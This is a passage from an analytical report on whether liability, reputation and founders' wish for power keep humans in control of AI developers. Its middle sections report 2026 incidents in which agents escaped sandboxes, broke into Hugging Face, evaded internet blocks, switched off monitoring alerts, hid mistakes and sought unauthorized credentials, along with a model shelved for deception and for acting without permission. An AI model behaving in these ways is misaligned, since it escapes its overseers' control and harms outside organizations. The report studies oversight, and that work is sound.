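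The lack of cover matters for human control because an insurer could have been its best enforcer. A company that insures a warehouse against fire inspects the sprinklers, since it will pay if they fail. An insurer that covered AI disasters would likewise have a reason to ask who examined a model before its release, and to charge more if nobody had. Insurers lose that incentive when they exclude AI. This could change. National Law Review points out that insurers first covered cyberattacks unintentionally, then excluded them, and later built a separate market for them. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few large AI losses to learn from.

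Shareholders would be the next to bear an uninsured loss, and the risk doesn't seem to have deterred them. Bloomberg Law mentions reports that investors ordered six times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale.

### What the lawsuits have tested so far

Developers have already paid for some harms. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance didn't cover the whole settlement. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities (promises to compensate another party for its losses) and that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. Rising premiums are one of the few ways liability already affects a developer's leaders.

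In October 2025, Asianet Newsable described two well-known lawsuits that OpenAI was fighting. One was the New York Times's suit for copyright infringement. The other was brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. A mother brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

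None of these cases turned on whether a person or an AI had made a key decision. Settlements also leave no ruling on how much care a developer has to take. The parents' complaint against OpenAI comes closest, because they named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and accused him of overruling safety staff who wanted more time for testing. If the accusation is true, a person did control the release, and the fault was in his decision. Lawyers can attack a bad human decision as easily as the lack of one, so a company doesn't escape liability just by having someone in charge.

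### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it lacks the money to pay what a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to prevent harm, because losses beyond their own wealth fall on other people.

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. It could halve that chance by spending 3 on a precaution, such as a team of people who repeat the main safety tests without the firm's AI.

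| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Expected payment by the firm | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 3 |
| Total cost to society | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost to the firm | 1 | 3.5 |

The precaution costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 5, so society is better off with it. But the firm can lose no more than the 100 it has, so the precaution would save it only 0.5, and the firm doesn't buy it. The purchase would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had more than 600 to lose.

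Full insurance would solve the problem. If an insurer covered the whole 1,000 and could see whether the firm had taken the precaution, it would cut the premium from about 10 to about 5, and the firm would spend 3 to save 5. Anthropic's warning about insurance is serious because, if no insurer can cover the largest losses, neither the firm nor anyone else with money at stake has sufficient reason to pay for the human team.

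Whether a real developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. Its settlement with the authors who sued it came to just over 1% of that. If an AI agent caused $5 billion of damage at a bank, Anthropic could pay the full amount, so it would have good reason to prevent the accident. The objection from liability works well at this scale.

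Liability works much less well for disasters in the trillions. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites estimates that the company would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion on the stock market. Its owners would lose most of this in a catastrophe, so they have far more at stake than the cash alone. But the victims couldn't collect it, because the share price would collapse before any court ruled. Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, so other creditors would compete for what was left. Once the owners have lost everything, they lose nothing more if the harm is ten times larger, and disasters on that scale are the main reason the deference scenario is worrying.

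### If the AI makes fewer mistakes

Liability has a second weakness, which would remain even if every developer could pay for any harm. A company pays damages because someone was hurt, so if AI systems make better decisions than people do, it will pay less by letting them decide, and a human reviewer who overrules them may increase the damages. Fear of lawsuits then becomes a reason to delegate. That may be fine if the AI really is better at every kind of decision, but a company would have trouble finding out whether it is.

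Suppose a firm with assets of 100 can leave certain decisions either to people or to an AI. People cause a harm of 20 in 10% of years and a catastrophic harm of 1,000 in 0.1% of years. The AI causes the smaller harm in 2% of years but the catastrophic one in 0.5%.

| Expected cost per year | People decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller harms | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Catastrophe, full cost | 1.0 | 5.0 |
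| Catastrophe, firm's share | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total for society | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Total for the firm | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The AI nearly doubles the expected harm but cuts the firm's own costs by more than half, so society should prefer people and the firm should prefer the AI. The firm's leaders might not know they were making this trade. Within a few years they would notice that the AI had caused fewer ordinary accidents, but a risk of one catastrophe in 200 years looks the same as one in 1,000 until a catastrophe happens. No one knows whether real AI systems have this pattern of errors, but an AI that is careful in familiar situations and occasionally goes badly wrong in new ones would have it.

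### How a jury might see it

Defenders of the objection can reply that a jury in a lawsuit considers one disaster and the people it hurt, rather than comparing accident rates. If jurors learn that nobody at the company read the test results before the release, they may fault the company for not using human judgment, regardless of the AI's record. They would also be judging the AI just after a visible failure, when people trust algorithms least.

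American juries can also award punitive damages to punish a defendant that knowingly disregarded other people's safety. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". That warning protects the company against shareholder claims, but it also makes punitive damages somewhat easier to seek, because an injured member of the public could cite it as proof that the company knew the danger. The Decoder reports that insurers already fear enormous verdicts against young technology companies.

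Some evidence suggests that juries respond to how a company made its decision. In a 2000 experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily when it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. That supports the reply, since an AI's safety assessment may be full of such calculations. But jurors in the experiment were punishing companies whose human managers had thought about the risk. Executives could conclude that they should hide the reasoning rather than do it themselves.

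Punitive damages do little about the judgment-proof problem, because a company that can't pay compensatory damages in full can't pay an additional penalty either. They are most useful for moderate harms, where compensatory damages already give a developer a reason to be careful. The US Supreme Court has also said they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages.

Executives have more to fear from suits against them personally, which can take their own savings. An injured person can generally sue an executive who took part in the wrong, but not one who merely ran the company. This gives executives a reason to decide carefully, but it can also give them a reason to stay out of the decision. An executive who never looks at the tests may still face a claim that she supervised badly, but it will be harder to tie her to the harm than if she had personally cut the tests short.

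A company may also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An executive who has an hour to read 300 pages before signing off on a release could be just as easy to blame, with less chance of preventing the harm than a driver who could brake.

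### Liability when a rival is close

A company that expects to lose a race has less to fear from a lawsuit, because it may soon be worth little. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Suppose the firm with assets of 100 believes that the precaution costing 3 would also delay it, adding a 10% chance of losing everything to a competitor. The precaution now costs it about 13 and still saves it only 0.5 in expected damages. Even a firm that could pay for the whole disaster would save only 5, so it would also refuse the precaution.

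Fast capability growth also makes the risk harder to price. An insurer can adjust its prices every year, much sooner than a court can rule on a new kind of accident. But if the models change completely between renewals, last year's claims are a poor guide to this year's risk.

Lawmakers could strengthen liability by requiring every developer to carry a lot of insurance, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The United States has required something similar of nuclear power companies since 1957. They must buy private insurance for each site, and later changes to the law also make them all contribute if an accident at any site costs more than that insurance will pay. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their reactors. The law also caps what the industry owes in total, so the largest losses could still fall on the public. A similar scheme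 for AI would give developers and their insurers a reason to demand human review of key decisions, but only as long as it reduced the claims they expected to pay.

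## Reputation: OpenAI's pauses after the 2026 agent incidents

According to the objection from reputation, a developer loses business, staff and political goodwill once outsiders see that it has lost control of its AI, so its leaders will take care to keep control. Customers, employees and politicians can respond to an accident the same week, while courts and insurers take months or years.

Skeptics' best evidence for this is how OpenAI responded in 2026 after the public learned that its agents had broken into other organizations' computers. People at OpenAI halted training runs, delayed one model and shelved another, so they could still stop the work, however much of it the company had handed to AI by then.

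### What OpenAI stopped

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents on July 19. They linked the agents to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the link on July 21.

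OpenAI first restricted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI had also delayed its next model, Astra, which looked dangerously good at hacking. It released Astra on September 3.

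On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and abandoned the model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

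OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23 and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted the stop | Delay before the stop | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Security alert on July 19 | 8 days after the attack on Hugging Face began | Varied by job |
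| Training of models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | Not disclosed | Two weeks |
| Largest planned training run | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Not disclosed | Until August 28 |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Evidence of its hacking ability | Stopped before release | Released 27 days after the announcement |
| Training run of September 20 | Alert from an AI monitor | About 2.5 hours after a person began to look | Permanent |
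| Other work with the most capable models | The September 20 run | Five days at most | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Stopped before release | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

OpenAI says that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Its only figure is that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The pauses were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August while the largest ones waited. If the hold on the largest run began after the July 19 alert, it lasted less than six weeks, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

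### Who decided, and on what information

OpenAI does not name the person who ordered the summer pauses in its two posts about them, so outsiders can't tell whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, weighed the evidence himself or approved a plan others had drafted.

More is known about the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers raised concerns during testing, and the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the reasons to the Wall Street Journal. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness" on difficult tasks and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. This looks like real authority,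 because people had test results, saw that a selling point conflicted with safety, and refused a planned release.

The July stop is less reassuring, because people could have acted much sooner. An agent first got onto the internet on May 26, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. A critical commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, says the team saw what the agents were doing and decided not to halt the work or tell anyone higher up. Either way, during the 54 days between May 26 and the alert on July 19, the leaders had the authority to stop the agents but lacked information that some of their staff had.

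A company can't stop an agent to protect its reputation if it doesn't know what the agent has done. California says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI learned of this only in August. The Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models, most of which had happened months earlier without the companies' knowledge.

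By September OpenAI had much better monitoring, which flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but staff still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were then confused about whether it should have. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was one of those, staff took five times as long as the rule allows, while the company was already under intense public scrutiny.

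OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That should fix the mechanical part of the delay, but it won't help much when people can't decide whether to give the order.

Restarting training is a key decision too, and it attracted less attention than the pauses. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is a sensible test, but the people who approved the restart had to trust that the agents had reported every escape route they found, or that monitors would have caught them hiding one. The public heard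 about the restart three weeks later, too late for criticism to affect the decision.

### Reputation and the other possible causes

To isolate the effect of reputation, it helps to ask what OpenAI would have done if nobody outside could ever have found out.

OpenAI would surely have stopped the agents on July 19 even if no journalist was going to hear of it. They had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and any company would try to expel an intruder that had done this. OpenAI had also paused internal access to a different model after seeing new kinds of failure during limited use by its staff. It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring, as it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Those failures hadn't caused a public scandal, so concern about safety or reliability seems to have been enough to prompt the pause.

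The company's own rules explain some of the other stops. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at the "Critical" level for hacking needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI cited this requirement when it delayed Astra. In September, the agent reached the live internet, although OpenAI's written argument that training was safe had depended on the model being unable to do so.

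But OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them. It was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A voluntary rule is hard to drop partly because breaking it in public is embarrassing, so reputation may have had some influence through the rules.

Political pressure is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay Astra. The company's public-affairs newsletter also promoted the August pause under the title *Pacing our model development*. OpenAI clearly thought slowing down would impress someone, but it can't have been relying on President Trump, who said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A pause could please state prosecutors while annoying the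 federal government.

The dates of the September pause also don't settle whether bad publicity led OpenAI to widen it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI later said the pause, which ended on October 1, had lasted 11 days, so it would have started on September 20, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI may have counted from the moment it stopped the first run, in which case the wider pause could still have been a response to the publicity.

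Reputation probably mattered most for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was headed for ChatGPT and Codex, where customers would have discovered that it misreported its actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the cancellation came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. Still, the researchers who objected may simply have thought the model unsafe, and a model that misreports its work is a poor product whatever its effect on reputation.

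Outside attention had its clearest effect on what OpenAI disclosed. In mid-September, after Reuters and others had reported unauthorized activity by its agents, the company revealed six more incidents. These included models hiding mistakes and seeking credentials they weren't allowed to have, according to Scripps News. Before that, secrecy had protected OpenAI's reputation. Researchers cited in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used a German website as a message board from May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and never disclosed it. NPR says OpenAI's incidents fell below the threshold for reporting under California law, so the company generally had no legal duty to disclose them.

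### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic was insisting that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins by its own models, so these pauses fit the pattern of stopping after a failure that outsiders know about.

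On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next flagship model in January instead of November. He said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and would wait longer if they hadn't made enough progress by January. Smaller research projects continued.

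This delay is better evidence for the skeptics than any of OpenAI's pauses, because people held back the largest and most expensive stage of training when no public failure had forced them to. Reputation may still have played a part. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for federal legislation, and a company that asks others to accept limits looks more credible if it has already accepted one. Anthropic had also completed its share sale 11 days earlier, so the announcement couldn't lower the price.

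Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was arguing that each developer should set its own pace, without industry-wide coordination. The delay supported his case that developers can be trusted to restrain themselves, so he had reason to publicize it. His statement shows that a delay can help a company's image, but gives little evidence of who at Meta decided on it or why.

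### What the incidents cost OpenAI

The objection works only if a visible failure hurts the developer. So far there's little sign that the 2026 incidents hurt OpenAI's business. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on September 29 that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. In mid-August, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion. Such a large rise in six weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may count revenue differently, but neither is evidence that customers were leaving.

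Customers had little direct reason to leave. OpenAI said the July events hadn't affected their data or the products they used, and the victims were mostly other organizations. A business unhappy with OpenAI would also have had to find a supplier with a better record, and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems too.

Investors weren't put off either. In September OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion, the Cyprus Mail reported. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, in what UA.News calls the largest share offering in history.

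Some employees left, although the best-known departures were from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, quit over the difficulty of overseeing models at the scale of current training. Both objected to the industry's pace of development, so a company couldn't have kept them just by avoiding a scandal. Others with similar fears stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

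Resignations can also weaken human control, because the people most likely to quit over safety are often those most likely to question an AI system's work or refuse to approve it.

The political consequences have been more serious. By September 12, more than 15 states had opened investigations of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had begun his own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on November 16. He blamed the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. OpenAI had itself reported the incidents to the state. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

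The fines may be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI's two named entities $400,000 in total, though the state may count violations more broadly. The bigger threat is that Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

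Scrutiny has also brought some outside evaluators into OpenAI, which signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked their work to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements give people outside the company's hierarchy a chance to find what its own staff missed or didn't pass on. But Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that. Apollo's team of six will have four months, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

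### Reliance that outsiders cannot see

When agents break into another company's systems, that company may disclose the attack. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The same agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Several researchers told NPR that this was much more worrying. OpenAI has published far less about that part of the incident and brought in no outside investigators for it.

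Leaders' reliance on AI is even less visible. Suppose executives approve a training run after reading a two-page summary written by an AI system, without checking the evidence behind it. Outsiders have no reason to ask how they decided if the run goes well, and even if it goes badly, journalists will probably write about what the agents did, as they did in July, and may never learn about the summary. Pistillo and colleagues note that developers' disclosures of how much they have handed to AI are voluntary and sporadic, and that each developer uses its own measures. ITPro's account of the four new assessments mentions models, training and safeguards, but no study of how OpenAI's leaders make decisions.

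Public pressure can even increase developers' reliance on AI for oversight. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised better monitoring, and most of what it built is AI systems that watch other AI systems. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". This help may well let people catch more misbehavior, but it also makes them depend more on AI to tell them when to step in. As California points out in its complaint, agents inside OpenAI have already suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. The outside investigation of the July attack also depended on AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that carried it out, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the investigators had relied so heavily on AI to analyze what happened.

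When capabilities grow quickly, discovering a problem late is more damaging, because agents become more capable during a delay like the 54 days before the July alert. Monitoring could shorten the delay for misbehavior it can detect. It wouldn't help with a bad research plan that executives approved because every AI system they consulted recommended it.

Competition didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing in August, even though Anthropic was saying that it had no need to, which supports the skeptics. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI still released Astra on September 3. If a rival is one month behind, as in AI Futures Project's later scenario, a two-week halt to all work would use up half the lead and a six-week halt would lose it. Reputation also protects control less when every developer has lost control of agents at some point. Customers and investors compare companies with one another,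 so no developer would have much to fear from another incident.

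## Personal power: founder control and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

The objection from personal power holds that people who fought for control of a company won't give it to a machine, because they want it for themselves. This motive would apply even if outsiders could never find out, whereas fear for the company's reputation protects only against failures they might discover.

Many founders seem willing to give up money for control. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), the business scholar Noam Wasserman compared 6,130 American startups and found that a company was worth roughly 17% to 22% less for each form of control its founders kept, whether the chief executive's job or control of the board. Part of the gap may arise because investors have less reason to push founders out of an unpromising company. But skeptics have in mind just this kind of founder, one who accepts a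 smaller fortune to stay in charge.

### How Anthropic's founders kept control

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. By then the company had five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders decide |
|---|---|---|
| F (a single share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors |
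| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the other four directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, so any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at 3.2% of Class A after the sale, and the other six own about as much each, so without the Class F share the founders would be a minority, with a little over a fifth of the ordinary shares.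 The Class F share was also a late addition. The first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the successive drafts.

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. Its majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others. The rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so Amodei would have won a vote that split the board along those lines.

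Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date and ends when most of the founders are gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic would then have a staggered board, in which only some of the directors face election each year. This makes it hard for an outsider to take over the company quickly.

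Mark Zuckerberg alone controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would give every shareholder one new nonvoting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg could then sell the new shares without losing any votes. Legal 500 reports that a shareholder has challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

These arrangements are good evidence that founders want to keep control. They also help skeptics because a chief executive whom shareholders can't remove can turn down a profitable release she thinks is unsafe. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

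But the share classes only determine which people can outvote others. A founder who approved everything Claude recommended would keep her vote, and the Class F share would continue because she hadn't left. The prospectus also seems to leave open who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board.

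### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

The best-known fight for control of a frontier developer took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board governed the company, and investors had no vote on its members. The board didn't need anyone's permission to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it did so on Friday, November 17, saying that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it.

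By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Outside lawyers later concluded that the board had acted within its authority and had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety.

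The board had complete formal authority over who ran OpenAI, but it still had to reinstate Altman because the company was worth very little without its researchers. Many of them liked Altman, and many stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had jobs and computers ready for them.

Skeptics can take some comfort from this, because Altman wanted his job back and got it within five days, so ambitious people evidently do fight for control. But he won because other people refused to work without him, and AI agents are taking over the work those people did. If agents ran most of the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive and lose much less when the staff walked out. A chief executive could also ignore a staff revolt against her decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden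 and Rose Hadshar, similarly argues that people who seize power in a country have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse, and that AI could remove that need.

Replacing the staff with AI agents would therefore make it easier for leaders to ignore other people, but it would also make the leaders dependent on the agents. Executives who came to distrust their AI systems could shut them down, much as OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman. But if the systems did most of the research, prepared the reports and ran the security, shutting them down might harm the company about as much as losing 700 employees would have harmed OpenAI. The executives could see this without any threat from the agents. A company could reduce the danger by keeping a second set of models, or enough skilled people, to carry on the work. Either would be expensive to maintain, and the company might never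 need it.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Economists have measured how much people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz gave one participant, the principal, the right to choose a project that would pay both her and a partner. She could keep that right or hand it to her partner. Whoever chose the project also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort her partner would have to put in for her to hand over the decision.

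At that point she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. The experimenters then turned each option into a lottery with the same chances and payments but no decision to make, and asked her what each was worth to her. Someone who cared only about the payments would have valued both lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17% more, because they had wanted that much extra to compensate them for losing control.

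David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found a similar preference with a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. By their own estimates of who would be right, they would have earned most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Founders have given years to their companies and chose to lead them, so they may well value control more than volunteers playing for small sums.

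Neither experiment let participants keep the decision while following someone else's advice, which is the option that matters most in the deference scenario. Participants had to give up the choice to benefit from their partner's work or knowledge. An executive with an AI adviser doesn't face that trade-off, because she can amend the proposal, sign it and announce it as hers. The analysts in the Herdagdelen experiment were in much the same position, and many felt that the recommendation was their own. A person can satisfy her wish for control this way while losing most of her real authority.

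### When people would rather not decide

People also don't want to make every decision themselves. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had one participant choose how to divide 20 points among four people. She could give everyone five, or give nine each to herself and a second participant and one each to the other two. She could also let the second participant make the choice instead. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to lose could pay to take points away from the others.

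When the division was unfair, the losers mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. Someone who passed the decision on therefore got much less of the blame, even though the participant who received it had the same reason to be greedy. People delegated considerably more often when they could be punished than when they couldn't.

A chief executive may want an AI's recommendation on decisions such as releasing a model over her safety staff's protests or closing a popular research team, mainly so that she can cite it later to deflect blame. Blame may not pass to software as easily as it passed to a person in laboratory experiments, since nobody can punish software and reporters will still ask who was in charge. Even so, the decisions she would most like to share blame for include some of those with the most severe effects.

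Leaders may also hand work to AI because they face fewer questions than when they give it to people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three quarters were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they just set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them seek profit without telling the machine how to get it.

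Köbis and colleagues also gave instructions to human agents and to large language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow instructions to cheat fully, and adding warnings to the models' instructions usually reduced this without stopping it. The stakes were small, and the models were older than those developers use now. But the result suggests why someone who enjoys power might prefer AI agents to staff. Employees can object to an order, leak it or resign, as several did in 2026. A leader who replaces them with more obedient agents has fewer people who can obstruct her or tell her she is making a mistake.

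### The dispute of November 2026

Six days after Anthropic's listing, an argument broke out among the companies' leaders over whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it could do so safely. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

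Leaders at rival companies had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

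Amodei answered Axios the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing government to AI was a bad idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up legitimate government or self-determination to get those decisions, and that the same argument ruled out government by AI.

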